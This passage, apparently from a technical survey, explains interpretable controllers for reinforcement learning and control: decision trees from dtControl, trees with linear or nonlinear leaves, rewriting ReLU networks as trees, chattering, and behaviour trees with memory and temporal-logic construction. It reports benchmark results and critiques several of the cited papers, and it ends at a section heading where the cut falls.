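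It can still produce small trees, because many tables list several safe actions per state. At each node, dtControl counts how many of the remaining states allow each action, and assigns to every state the most widely allowed of its own safe actions. It then looks for a test that separates the resulting groups, and counts again below it. The table compares the number of leaves with those of two simpler approaches, one that keeps all the safe actions and one that picks the smallest control input in advance:

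| Controller | Rows in table | All safe actions | Smallest input | Most common action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 271 | 127 | 56 | 6 |
| Heating for 10 rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 2,704 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 282 | 2 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 95,417 | 21,598 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | no choice | no choice |

The aircraft table has only one action per state, so there was no freedom to use, and the tree stayed enormous.

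The three tests in the heating tree reduce to one condition for each of the two heaters, which is on exactly when the temperature in one particular room is at most 20.625 degrees. Ashok and colleagues point out that the building therefore needs two temperature sensors instead of ten. The cruise control tree made the car slow down when the car in front was far away. The tree matched its table, so this behaviour exposed a mistake in the model used to produce the table.

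"Push right" in such a tree means only that pushing right is safe, and pushing left may have been equally safe. The tree also gives an action for states that have no row in the table, where the proof doesn't apply.

Because the fit must be exact, an axis-aligned tree has to represent a diagonal or curved boundary as a staircase and reproduce every step. Tests from experts can help. For example, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so an engineer might supply a test that compares the gap ahead with a multiple of speed squared. This one test could replace a long series of separate thresholds on gap and speed. In dtControl 2, the 2021 version, experts had to write templates for these tests by hand.

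### Allowing a small loss

Matching every row of a controller's table exactly is wasteful when most rows barely affect the result. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, July 2026) extends the tool to systems with random outcomes and lets the user set a permitted loss, ε. The finished tree's expected result from the starting state, such as its probability of reaching a goal, is then guaranteed to be within ε of the best possible.

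The program passes a finite model to Storm, a model checker, which calculates the best achievable result and a controller that achieves it. The program then removes states whose action makes no difference. Some are unreachable, some allow any action, and some lead to the same later state whatever the controller does. It also removes states where the best and worst behaviour from then on differ by less than ε. It uses the expressions that define the model's transitions as extra candidate tests, which saves the expert some work. Finally, the program tries replacing pairs of leaves with single leaves. Storm checks each smaller tree, and the program accepts it only if the total loss stays within ε.

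If the program listed every action that looks optimal, the resulting tree might never reach its goal. For example, if two rooms each have an exit and a door to the other room, both actions are optimal in both rooms because the controller can always leave later, but a tree that always takes the connecting door never leaves. For goals of this kind, the program keeps only actions that have some chance of bringing the goal closer, or chooses at random where all the actions are equally good.

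In a small example, a robot on a hillside grid must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of sliding it south instead. dtControl 2 produced a tree with 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant decisions reduced this to 21 with no loss, and permitting a loss of ε = 0.001 reduced it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down. These rules are easy to remember but not quite optimal, because the robot risks sliding back into an obstacle when it goes up first.

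Kinská and colleagues tested the program on 38 benchmark models, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They ran 12 configurations on each and kept the smallest tree, which was always smaller than dtControl 2's, and more than 100 times smaller on 12 models. The number of models with a tree of at most 15 nodes was 15 at ε = 0, 28 at one in a million and 30 at 0.01. Numerical problems at ε = 0 may account for part of the first jump. Three of the models show where the savings come from:

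| Model | dtControl 2 | dtControl 2+ε |
|---|---|---|
| Processes sharing a resource | 171,373 nodes | 1 node |
| Processes passing tokens | 1,317 nodes | no decisions needed |
| Two stations sharing a cable | 125 nodes | 5 nodes at ε = 10⁻⁶, 3 at ε = 0.01 |

In the first two, the goal is certain to be reached whatever order the processes take turns in, so the old trees recorded thousands of choices that had no effect on reaching it. Knowing the model helped more here than allowing imprecision.

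At ε = 0.01, 18 models needed only a single leaf. A one-leaf tree reads as "always do this", but where that action isn't available, the controller picks an available one at random. The guarantee covers only the result from the starting state, so a rule may be badly wrong in states that the system rarely reaches. Because ε is an absolute amount, if the best controller fails once in a million runs, a tree within 0.01 of it could fail once in a hundred.

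*1–2–3–Go!* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) handles models too large for Storm. It solves small versions of a system, such as a protocol with two or three participants, fits a tree to the optimal controllers and uses that tree on much larger versions. In one example, a chain of blocks, the rule "if x > 0, take action b; otherwise, take action a" is optimal for any number of blocks. The tree transfers because its test doesn't depend on the size of the system. The trees came close to the optimum on most of the paper's benchmarks, but there is no guarantee of this at sizes that no tool can check.

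### What each route needs

The table includes distillation for comparison. "Model" means a complete finite model with all transition probabilities.

| Route | Teacher | Model | Simulator | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, as in VIPER | yes | no | yes | none that covers CART trees |
| Soft tree, then hardening | no | no | yes | none, and hardening can ruin the return |
| SYMPOL | no | no | yes | the trained tree is the one in use, but its return may be low |
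| Search, as in Demirović and colleagues | no | no | yes, deterministic | best tree for the chosen thresholds, size and starting states |
| OMDT | no | yes | no | best tree of the chosen size, if the solver finishes |
| SPOT | no | yes | no | best tree in each round, if the solver finishes; best overall only under strict conditions |
| dtControl | yes, a proved controller | only to build the teacher | no | the proof still holds for every state in the table |
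| dtControl 2+ε | no, it computes its own | yes | no | result from the starting state within ε of the best |
| Small to large, as in Azeem and colleagues | no, it computes its own | yes, of small versions | no | none for the larger versions |

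## Rules for continuous actions

A cart-pole controller that can only push left or right needs just two conclusions for its rules. If it can apply any force between −3 and 3, it has infinitely many actions, and the designer has to decide what to put at a leaf. A leaf can hold a constant, such as a force of 1.2, as in SYMPOL's trees, or a formula that calculates the force from the features. Constants make each rule simple but sometimes require far too many rules, while formulas keep the tree small but make much of the controller's behaviour depend on arithmetic rather than logic.

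### What constants cost

Suppose a controller has two features, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the ideal action is u = −10(x₁ + x₂). How many constant leaves does an axis-aligned tree need to stay within 0.1 of this action everywhere?

Each leaf covers a rectangle with sides *a* and *b*, and the ideal action changes by 10(*a* + *b*) between the rectangle's lower left and upper right corners. A constant can be within 0.1 of all the values in the rectangle only if they span at most 0.2, so *a* + *b* can be at most 0.02. The largest rectangle that meets this limit is a square with sides of 0.01 and an area of 0.0001. The whole state space has an area of 4, so the tree needs at least 4/0.0001 = 40,000 leaves. A 200 by 200 grid of these squares reaches this minimum. If a leaf can contain the formula for the ideal action instead of a constant, a single leaf gives the exact action everywhere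 and the tree needs no tests.

Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of leaves by four. With four features of equal weight instead of two, the number rises from 40,000 to about 26 billion. This is worse than the staircase for an oblique boundary between two actions, because here the ideal action changes everywhere and not only at the boundary. With two features, oblique tests can cut the square into diagonal strips. Since u ranges from −20 to 20 and each strip can cover a span of 0.2, 200 constant leaves would be enough.

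A controller may not need this much accuracy to do its job, so the effect on return is a separate question. Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, distilled networks into axis-aligned trees of depth 6 with VIPER, once with constant leaves and once with linear ones. The table gives mean returns over ten runs:

| Task | Constant leaves | Linear leaves |
|---|---|---|
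| Half Cheetah | 1,764 | 3,429 |
| Walker2D | 711 | 2,847 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 619 | 2,139 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2,080 | 4,380 |
| BipedalWalker | 204 | 278 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −6.3 | −4.3 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 334 |
| Pendulum | −196 | −267 |

Linear leaves did better on six of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. They made no difference on Swimmer and did worse on Pendulum.

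### A rule that selects a control law

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, show a tree with linear leaves for a version of LunarLander in which both engines have continuous thrust. One of its path rules is:

- if the left leg is not touching the ground AND the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 AND the angular velocity is above 0, set the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5

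The rule combines ordinary logical conditions with an arithmetic conclusion. The command to the side engines changes sign at an angle of about 0.05 radians, so the same rule can push the craft in either direction. Someone who knows only that the rule applies can identify the control law in force but can't tell what the engines will do.

A reader can therefore no longer write one logical formula per action, only one per control law. A question about the action can still become a logical condition, but it needs an extra test at each leaf. On this path, "the side engines receive a positive command" means that the three conditions hold AND the angle is above 0.051. If a leaf's control law uses several features, the extra test is oblique, even when every test in the tree is axis-aligned.

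A program can also easily find the range of actions for a given range of states. A linear formula reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners of a box, so the program can visit each leaf, work out which part of the box belongs to it, and calculate the two extremes. Paleja and colleagues show that this takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. For angles between −0.1 and 0.1, the side engines on this path receive commands between −1.48 and 0.48. But the path doesn't test the angle, so its conditions alone don't limit the formula's value.

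Rules for continuous actions are also harder to shorten. In a tree with two constant actions, many leaves give the same action, so the reader can often drop conditions. Two linear leaves produced by training almost never contain exactly the same formula, so the procedure for dropping conditions would keep nearly all of them, even one that separates −10θ from −10.01θ. To get shorter rules, the reader has to decide how large a difference in the action to ignore.

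### Interpretable continuous control trees

The lander's tree is an interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT), a type introduced in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022). Hardening a soft tree after training can damage it, so the method hardens the tree at every step of training instead.

Whenever the tree runs, each test keeps only its highest-weighted feature and gives a yes-or-no answer. The gradients come from the soft version, using the same straight-through step as SYMPOL.

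Similarly, each leaf has another set of weights that ranks the features, and its formula uses only the highest-ranked ones. Before training starts, the designer chooses how many leaves the tree has and how many features each formula may use.

Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on two standard tasks and four driving simulations. In one simulation, a car has to stay in a curving lane. In the others, it has to smooth the flow of traffic on a ring road or a figure-of-eight. Inverted pendulum is cart-pole with a continuous force. The table gives mean returns over five training runs:

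| Controller | Inverted pendulum | LunarLander | Lane keeping | Ring, one lane | Ring, several lanes | Figure-of-eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree with relabelling, constant leaves | 777 | 185 | 395 | 121.5 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| ICCT, constant leaves | 984 | 192 | 374 | 120.5 | 1,272 | 1,004 |
| ICCT, one feature per formula | 1,000 | 190 | 438 | 121.6 | 1,270 | 1,072 |
| ICCT, two features per formula | 1,000 | 258 | 459 | 121.9 | 1,280 | 1,089 |
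| ICCT, all features | 1,000 | 301 | 477 | 120.7 | 1,249 | 994 |
| Soft tree with linear leaves | 1,000 | 289 | 470 | 120.1 | 1,244 | 1,011 |
| The same type, hardened after training | 84 | −127 | −39,826 | 97.9 | 640 | 246 |
| Large network | 1,000 | 299 | 478 | 121.7 | 1,012 | 1,104 |

Trees hardened after training performed very badly on almost every task, while the ICCTs came close to the large network or beat it. Formulas helped most on LunarLander and lane keeping. On LunarLander, a tree with two-feature formulas in its eight leaves beat one with 32 constant leaves by 66 points. In the three traffic tasks, formulas over all the features did slightly worse than formulas over two, so using the more readable version did not reduce performance there. The best tree on the figure-of-eight had constant leaves.

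The paper's headline result is that ICCTs beat networks by up to 33 per cent in driving. The figure comes from the multi-lane ring road, where Paleja and colleagues compare their best tree with the average of three networks. One of those networks had only 221 parameters and scored 646. The tree beat the best network, which scored 1,240, by about 3 per cent.

A small change to a tree can affect safety more than it affects the average return. On a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, a tree with four leaves and two features per formula had the highest return of eight controllers and attempted no unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. A four-leaf tree with one feature per formula attempted 30, although its return was only 6 per cent lower.

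Later work has tried to learn the size of the tree during training. *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025) adds a gate to every test and penalizes open gates. When a gate is closed, every state takes the same branch, so the test has no effect. On LunarLander, with formulas over all eight features, the finished controller had a single leaf. Its return was 285, compared with 279 for a fixed tree with eight leaves and 287 for a network.

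A tree with one leaf has no conditions, so the controller is a weighted sum for each engine, limited to the allowed range, and contains no logic to read. In this task, the tests apparently contributed very little once the formulas could use every feature. With one feature per formula, the tree kept three leaves but scored only 130. The comparison between the two kinds of tree is less reliable because Hellouin de Menibus could not run the original ICCT code, and the replacement scored 78 with two features per formula, whereas Paleja and colleagues had reported 258.

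### Rewriting a network as a tree

Arithmetic can also contain hidden conditions. When Lu and colleagues replaced a mobile network's controller with formulas, they allowed max as well as addition and multiplication. Max(*a*, *b*) is equivalent to the rule "if *a* > *b*, use *a*; otherwise use *b*".

Many neural networks consist almost entirely of such rules. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units have positive sums, the network computes a single linear formula, so it is piecewise linear overall.

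Orfanos uses this to rewrite a network as an oblique tree with linear leaves. Each test checks whether one unit's sum is positive. After the tests for the first layer, every unit in that layer is either zero or a known weighted sum of the features. The sums in the next layer are therefore weighted sums of the features too, and repeating the process for each layer expresses the output in the same form.

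In an example from the thesis, a network has two inputs and three hidden units with these sums:

- s₁ = −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4
- s₂ = 0.2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.6
- s₃ = x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2

The output is −2 max(0, s₁) − 2.4 max(0, s₂) + 1.2 max(0, s₃) + 1.4. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the sums are −1.35, −0.3 and 1.75. Only s₃ is positive, so the output is 1.2s₃ + 1.4 = 3.5. In terms of the inputs, 1.2s₃ + 1.4 is 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84. The path rule is "if s₁ ≤ 0 AND s₂ ≤ 0 AND s₃ > 0, output 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84", with each sum written out in terms of x₁ and x₂.

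The tree gives the same output as the network for every input, and a distilled tree is not guaranteed to do this. But the conversion rarely makes the network readable. A network with *n* hidden units becomes a tree of depth *n* with up to 2ⁿ leaves. The three units in the example give eight leaves, one of which no input can reach because the three sums are never all negative at once. With 32 units there are over four billion leaves, and with two layers of 256 units, a common size for controllers, more than 10¹⁵⁴. Each test also usually involves every feature.

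Most of these paths never come up in practice. Orfanos trained controllers with 32 hidden units for eight tasks and kept only the paths that the controller followed while running. This greatly reduced the number of paths, to roughly 240 to 6,200 depending on the task, but that is still far more than a person could read. The pruned tree may also differ from the network in states whose paths were deleted.

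A better way to get a small tree is to start with a small network. Orfanos's controllers with six hidden units, and so at most 64 leaves, had a mean return of 7,317 on Half Cheetah, more than twice that of the distilled trees with linear leaves. But Half Cheetah has 17 features, so a reader who follows one path has to read 102 weights before reaching the formulas at the leaf.

The most readable example in the thesis has a single hidden unit. It controls the car in MountainCar, where *x* is the position and *v* the velocity:

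- if −2.2 − 3.8x + 114.3v ≤ 0, push −6.1
- otherwise, push −102.3 − 169.8x + 5,116.5v

The task limits pushes to between −1 and 1, so −6.1 is a full push to the left. Orfanos then argues that the velocity terms dominate and shortens the controller to "if v ≤ 0, push fully left; otherwise, push fully right", which pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. The short version has an average return of 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the original.

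However, the two controllers are not equivalent. At a position of 0.4, the original switches at a velocity of about 0.03 instead of 0, a large difference when the top speed is 0.07. The exact rewriting produced the two formulas, but a person had to approximate them to get a rule that someone could remember.

### Trees for model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is a widely used method that normally has no stored rules. At each time step, a solver uses a model of the system to compute the next several actions that minimize an objective function. The controller carries out only the first action, then the solver repeats the computation from the new state. Solving at every step can be too slow for a fast system, so engineers often fit a network or a tree to the solver's solutions.

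In December 2025, Ren, Mao and colleagues proved in *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* that an exact tree always exists for linear MPC under several conditions. The next state must be a weighted sum of the current state and the action. The cost must be quadratic, and every non-zero action must add to it. The only limits allowed are fixed upper and lower bounds on the features and actions. The controller must also be able to measure the full state.

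Under these conditions, an older result says that the controller divides the states into a finite number of regions with flat borders and uses one linear formula in each. An oblique tree can use the borders as its tests and the formulas as its leaves. A simple case is the law u = −10(x₁ + x₂) with the force limited to between −2 and 2:

```
x₁ + x₂ > 0.2?
    yes: push −2
    no:  x₁ + x₂ < −0.2?
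             yes: push 2
             no:  push −10(x₁ + x₂)
```

Three leaves reproduce this law exactly. An axis-aligned tree could not do so even with linear leaves, because the borders between the regions are diagonal.

The theorem proves that a tree exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it. In the first test, a system with two state features and three regions, a tree of depth 2 trained on 100,000 solved examples had the same closed-loop cost as the solver to five digits. In the second test, a system with four state features, the control law had 58,227 regions, so an exact tree would need a depth of at least 16. Ren and colleagues instead trained a tree of depth 8, which can have at most 256 leaves. Its closed-loop cost was 0.46 per cent above the solver's, compared with 0.26 per cent for a network trained on the same data. The tree therefore approximated the control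 law well, but its leaves are not the law's regions.

An approximate tree can also introduce jumps. The original law is continuous, so the formulas of neighbouring regions agree at their shared border, but those of a trained tree need not. Ren and colleagues bound the tree's error by the sum of the largest error on the training examples, the largest jump between leaves, and a term that grows with the spacing of the examples and the steepness of the two laws. They prove that the closed loop remains stable if the total error, measurement errors and outside disturbances are all small enough.

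If the system is nonlinear, linear leaves may not be accurate enough. Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, studied a chemical reactor in which the reaction rate depends on the cube of the concentration. The controller sets the inlet flow from one feature, the concentration *x*. For trees of depth 2, the mean error in the flow was 1.87 with constant leaves, 0.42 with linear leaves and 0.06 with nonlinear leaves, which could combine up to 19 terms such as x³eˣ.

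Mean error again predicted performance poorly. In a simulation from one starting concentration, the tree with linear leaves deviated from the target 89 per cent more than MPC, and the nonlinear tree 1.9 per cent more. A single nonlinear formula without a tree deviated only 32 per cent more than MPC, although its mean error of 1.27 was three times that of the linear tree.

The nonlinear formulas can badly mislead a reader. When the concentration is at least 0.69, the tree sets the flow to

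71.983 + 1.088eˣ − 0.407x²eˣ + 0.421xe^(1/x)

The formula stays within 0.01 of 75 for every concentration from 0.69 to 0.9, the highest in the training data, although it looks like a complicated response to the concentration. The solver's answer in this region is always 75, and training happened to produce a combination of terms that cancel out. The useful rule is "if x ≥ 0.69, set the flow to 75", which a reader could have taken directly from a constant leaf.

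### Chattering

Constant leaves have another drawback, which appears only when the controller runs. Suppose a cart's position is *x*, each push changes the position by the amount of the push, and the goal is to bring the cart to 0. The controller has one test:

- if x > 0, push −0.1
- otherwise, push +0.1

If the cart starts at 0.05, the first push moves it to −0.05 and the next moves it back, so it alternates between the two positions forever, even though both rules seem sensible and describe the controller exactly. Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering".

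A linear leaf can avoid this switching. With u = −0.5x, the distance to the target halves at every step, from 0.05 to 0.025 to 0.0125. But too large a multiplier brings the problem back. With u = −2x, the cart moves from 0.05 to −0.05 and back, just as it does with the two constant leaves, and a larger multiplier would make the swings grow. A third constant leaf that applies zero force near the target would also stop the switching here, but it wouldn't hold up a pole, which starts to fall as soon as the controller stops pushing.

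A July 2026 experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* shows chattering in a distilled tree. The teacher was a network that balanced the inverted pendulum with smoothly varying forces between −3 and 3. The experimenters added random noise to its actions while recording them, so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. They then fitted a tree of depth 7 with constant leaves and gave it an extra feature, "pole urgency", which is the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. A threshold on this feature is an oblique test on those two variables.

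The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, so its return equalled the teacher's. But it kept switching its force rapidly between left and right, and the pole swung back and forth between two angles instead of standing nearly still. The return does not measure this, because it depends only on how long the pole stays up. On a real machine, the switching could wear out the motor.

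The paper gives the swing as about 0.5 radians to either side, but an episode ends when the pole leans more than 0.209 radians, so the two figures cannot both be right. The paper also says that the bounded swing mathematically proves the controller stable, but 50 successful episodes show only that it did not fail from those starting states.

The paper suggests smoothing the tree's output with a filter, which would blend each new force with earlier ones. This could reduce the wear, but the force on the cart would no longer be the one at the leaf. As with the delay in the flight-simulator autopilot, the rules would still give the tree's output exactly but would leave out a component that affects the cart's motion.

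## Hierarchical controllers and behaviour trees

So far, each rule has ended in an action or a formula for computing one. In a hierarchical controller, a rule can instead end in a skill, which is a smaller controller that selects the actions for one part of the job, such as approaching a ball. This can make the top-level rules very short, but to understand them a reader also has to know how long a skill keeps control and what happens when it fails.

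### Three ways to hand over control

The simplest design is an ordinary decision tree with skills at its leaves. The controller runs through the tree at every time step, so the rule "if the ball is far away, approach it" always holds. The tree can be rewritten as formulas as before, with skill names in place of actions.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) defines an option, or skill, by three parts: the set of states in which it may start, the controller that runs once it has started, and the probability that it stops in each state. A high-level controller chooses among the options. Under the "call-and-return" arrangement, the chosen option keeps control until it stops, so a high-level rule such as "if the ball is far away, approach it" describes the system's behaviour only at the moment of choice. Some systems instead reconsider the choice at every step, which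 brings them close to the first design.

Every node in a behaviour tree reports success, failure or running to its parent, which uses the report to decide what to run next. The leaves are either conditions, which succeed when true and fail when false, or actions, which are usually whole skills. Game developers invented behaviour trees for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists later adopted them. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) mentions their use in a self-driving truck project at Scania and in the home robot Jibo.

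### When a node succeeds, fails or runs

At every time step, the root sends a signal called a tick. A Sequence node passes it to its children from left to right and stops at the first child that does not succeed. A Fallback node does the same but stops at the first child that does not fail. In both cases, the node reports the status of the last child it ticked.

Let S₁, F₁ and R₁ stand for "the first child succeeds", "fails" and "is running", and S₂, F₂ and R₂ for the same statements about the second child. The definitions then give these formulas for a node with two children:

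| The node | Sequence | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds if | S₁ AND S₂ | S₁ OR (F₁ AND S₂) |
| fails if | F₁ OR (S₁ AND F₂) | F₁ AND F₂ |
| is running if | R₁ OR (S₁ AND R₂) | R₁ OR (F₁ AND R₂) |

When both children are conditions, neither ever returns Running, so a Sequence is AND and a Fallback is OR. A node with three children behaves like two nested nodes with two children each.

The same definitions show when a tick reaches a given action. At every Sequence above the action, all children to the left of the branch containing it must have succeeded. At every Fallback above it, all children to the left of that branch must have failed. The action runs when all these statements are true, and it keeps control as long as they stay true and it reports running.

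Here is part of a tree for a robot that picks up a ball, adapted from an example by Colledanchise and Ögren:

```
Sequence
    Fallback
        ball found?
        find ball
    Fallback
        ball close?
        approach ball
    grasp ball
```

For the tick to reach "approach ball", the first Fallback must succeed and "ball close?" must fail. The condition is therefore

(ball found OR (NOT ball found AND "find ball" succeeds)) AND NOT ball close.

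If "find ball" returns success only when the robot knows where the ball is, the part in the inner brackets can never be true, which leaves an ordinary path rule, "if the ball is found AND NOT close, approach it". If somebody takes the ball out of the gripper and throws it across the room, this rule applies again and the robot goes after the ball, so no separate rule is needed for that case.

This simplification depends on how the programmer coded the skill to report success or failure, which the tree does not show. For example, if the door is already unlocked when the tick reaches "unlock door", one version of the skill may report success at once, while another may try to turn the key further and report failure. Colledanchise and Ögren recommend putting the success condition into the tree, as in Fallback(door unlocked?, unlock door), so that a reader can see it.

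### Translating "if P do A, otherwise B"

The standard translation of this rule is Fallback(Sequence(P, A), B). The tick reaches B when the Sequence fails. According to the table, this happens when P is false, or when P is true and A fails. B therefore runs under the condition

NOT P OR A fails,

whereas the original rule runs B only when P is false.

A decision tree might contain the rule "if the battery is low, recharge; otherwise, carry on working". If the charger is broken and "recharge" reports failure, the translated behaviour tree sends a robot with a low battery back to work. Colledanchise and Ögren's proof that the translation matches the decision tree assumes that every action always reports running. A weaker assumption would be enough: that no action ever fails and that the tree keeps running after a success. Under either assumption, the behaviour tree loses its ability to respond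 to failure.

A designer can block the unwanted case with a second condition, as in Fallback(Sequence(P, A), Sequence(NOT P, B)). If A fails while P is true, the tree returns failure and B does not run. But designers often want B to run when A fails. A robot that enters a building with Fallback(use front door, use back door) goes to the back door because the front door did not work. A decision tree would need a separate test for whether the front door works, and the robot may only find that out by trying it.

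### A thermostat that remembers

All the formulas so far use only the current features and the current reports of the skills. A thermostat might switch the heater on below 19 degrees, switch it off above 21, and otherwise leave it as it was. The gap prevents the rapid switching that a single threshold at 20 would cause.

At 20 degrees, the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. A formula over the current temperature alone has only one truth value at 20 degrees, so no such formula can describe this controller.

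One extra variable solves the problem. Let *m* be true if the heater was on at the previous step, and let T be the temperature. The heater is on exactly when

T < 19 OR (*m* AND T ≤ 21).

After each step, the controller sets *m* to the new state of the heater. Starting with the heater off, a run might look like this:

| Step | Temperature | *m* | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | false | off |
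| 2 | 18.5 | false | on |
| 3 | 20 | true | on |
| 4 | 21.5 | true | off |
| 5 | 20 | false | off |

The formula is again an ordinary DNF, but to describe the controller you also need the update rule for *m* and its starting value. Options under call-and-return have such a variable built in. If the option "heat" may start below 19 degrees and stops above 21, the thermostat's memory is which option is running.

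When a behaviour tree relies on a stored variable, a reader who can't see that variable can't predict the action. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*, discuss a robot that recharges when its battery is below 10 per cent and otherwise works. Around that level, it may switch rapidly between the two. Adding a variable called "recharging", which stays true until the battery is full, stops the switching. But somebody who sees the robot at 50 per cent can't tell what it will do next, and the tree doesn't show when the variable becomes false. Biggar and colleagues prefer to make the memory visible by putting a small two-state diagram above the tree, with one state for recharging and one for everything else.

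Sometimes a controller can sense what it would otherwise have to store. In another battery example, by Colledanchise and Ögren, a robot away from the charger works as long as its battery is above 20 per cent, while a robot at the charger stays there until the battery is full. The robot's position replaces the "recharging" variable, and anyone can see it. The drawback is that a robot that passes the charger at 50 per cent on its way somewhere else will stop and charge fully.

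The wording of a condition can also make a rule depend on memory. Testing "if you have opened the door, walk through" requires a record of the past, even though the rule looks like it is about the current state. "If the door is open, walk through" can be tested from the current state alone, and it also works when somebody else opened the door.

### What controllers with and without memory can express

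Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, work out exactly how much difference memory makes. They treat a controller as a function from the whole history of inputs to an action. The inputs are a finite set of yes-or-no facts, which may include the skills' reports. A controller is "reactive" if its action depends only on the latest input.

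If no extra variables are added, decision lists, decision trees and behaviour trees can each express every reactive controller and no others. A decision list can do this with one rule for each possible input. A behaviour tree without memory is reactive, so some decision tree chooses the same action in every case, provided the decision tree can also test the skills' reports. The earlier points about path rules and redundant conditions therefore apply to that decision tree.

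The strongest class consists of finite-state machines. Such a machine has a finite number of internal states, each with its own action, and its inputs determine when it moves from one state to another. The thermostat is a machine with two states. Lists, trees and behaviour trees are as expressive as these machines once they can read and write a variable. In the proof, the variable stores the number of the machine's current state, and the tree has one branch per state. Each branch carries out that state's action and updates the variable. Adding a variable to a finite-state machine does not make it more expressive, because a machine with *n* states and a variable with *k* values can be rewritten as a machine with *n* × *k* states.

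Behaviour trees with memory nodes lie strictly between these two classes. One kind of memory node is a Sequence that records which children have succeeded and does not tick them again until the whole Sequence has finished. Another kind always returns success once its child has succeeded. Such a node can express "do A until it succeeds, then do B forever", which no reactive controller can. Biggar and colleagues also describe a machine with three actions that no tree with memory nodes can copy. At one point, any tree built to copy it has to return failure at the root, which clears the memory of its Sequences and Fallbacks, but the machine must still keep track of its state.

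The equivalence at the top does not make the resulting rules readable. In the tree that copies a machine, the order of the branches has no meaning, and no branch can be understood alone because each depends on a number that another branch wrote. Biggar and colleagues conclude that a designer who needs this kind of behaviour should usually draw the machine itself.

If behaviour trees can't express more than decision trees, their advantage may be easier maintenance. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, prove that replacing a subtree affects the rest of the structure no more than replacing a single action would. An engineer who has verified a controller can therefore change one part and recheck only that part. Biggar et al. demonstrate this on a controller for a solar-powered drone.

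### Temporal logic for sequences of subgoals

A rule like "if the ball is close, grasp it" concerns a single moment, while "get the cheese, then go home" concerns a whole run. Linear temporal logic can express the second kind of statement. The version for finite runs adds four operators to AND, OR and NOT:

- X *p*: *p* is true at the next step
- F *p*: *p* is true now or at some later step
- G *p*: *p* is true now and at every later step
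- *p* U *q*: *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that

The cheese task is `F(cheese AND F home)`, which means that at some point the mouse has the cheese, and at that point or later it is home. Adding `AND G NOT fire` requires the mouse to stay out of the fire throughout.

Neupane, Mercer and Goodrich (2023), in *Designing Behavior Trees from Goal-Oriented LTLf Formulas*, turn formulas of this kind into behaviour trees. In outline, each task has the form

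postcondition OR (precondition AND action),

so the robot acts only if the result isn't already there and the precondition holds. OR becomes a Fallback. AND becomes a Parallel node, which ticks all its children and here needs all of them to succeed. U becomes a Sequence. F becomes a node that remembers whether its child has succeeded and restarts it after a failure, up to a set number of times. This node needs memory, since "at some point" can't be checked from the current state alone.

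The construction guarantees that a run satisfies the formula whenever the tree returns success, but not that the tree will ever succeed. Neupane and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a mouse's moves were unreliable, using a standard planner to choose its actions. When the planner's rewards penalised each step heavily, runs got shorter because the mouse ended up in the fire, and the success rate dropped.

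The guarantee also covers only what the formula requires. For the mouse, the paper uses (F *get cheese*) U (F *return home*), where the names in italics stand for whole task formulas. This formula does not require the mouse to get the cheese. An Until is true immediately if its right-hand side is already true, and the right-hand side here, "the mouse will be home at some point", is true from the first step of any run that reaches home. A mouse that never leaves home therefore satisfies the formula. The tree does enforce the order, because its Sequence starts the second task only after the first has succeeded, so the proof guarantees less than the tree enforces.

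In a second test, a Fetch robot (a single arm on a wheeled base) had to stack a "key" block on a "door" block, move both out of a marked area, and then fetch a "prize" block. The comparison program linked the same skills with plain if-else code.

| Trials | If-else program | Behaviour tree |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 10 of 10 succeeded | 10 of 10 succeeded |
| A person moves or removes a block | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

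The tree could retry a failed task once, but the if-else program could not, so the experiment mainly shows the value of checking the result and retrying. It does not show that this requires temporal logic.

A related approach uses a state machine, with memory in the states and logic on the arrows between them. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks such as making a book, for which an agent first needs paper and leather, in either order. The machine's state records which subgoals the agent has reached, and each arrow is labelled with a DNF formula over events, such as "A happens AND B does not". Two formulas on arrows out of the same state must not both be true at once, so the next state is always clear.

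One machine can also call another, for example a "paper" machine, and the learning program treats each call as an option. Writing the whole task as a single machine can require exponentially more states. The machines describe only the task and the agent's progress through it. The agent learns how to move separately for each subgoal.

### Readable rules over neural skills

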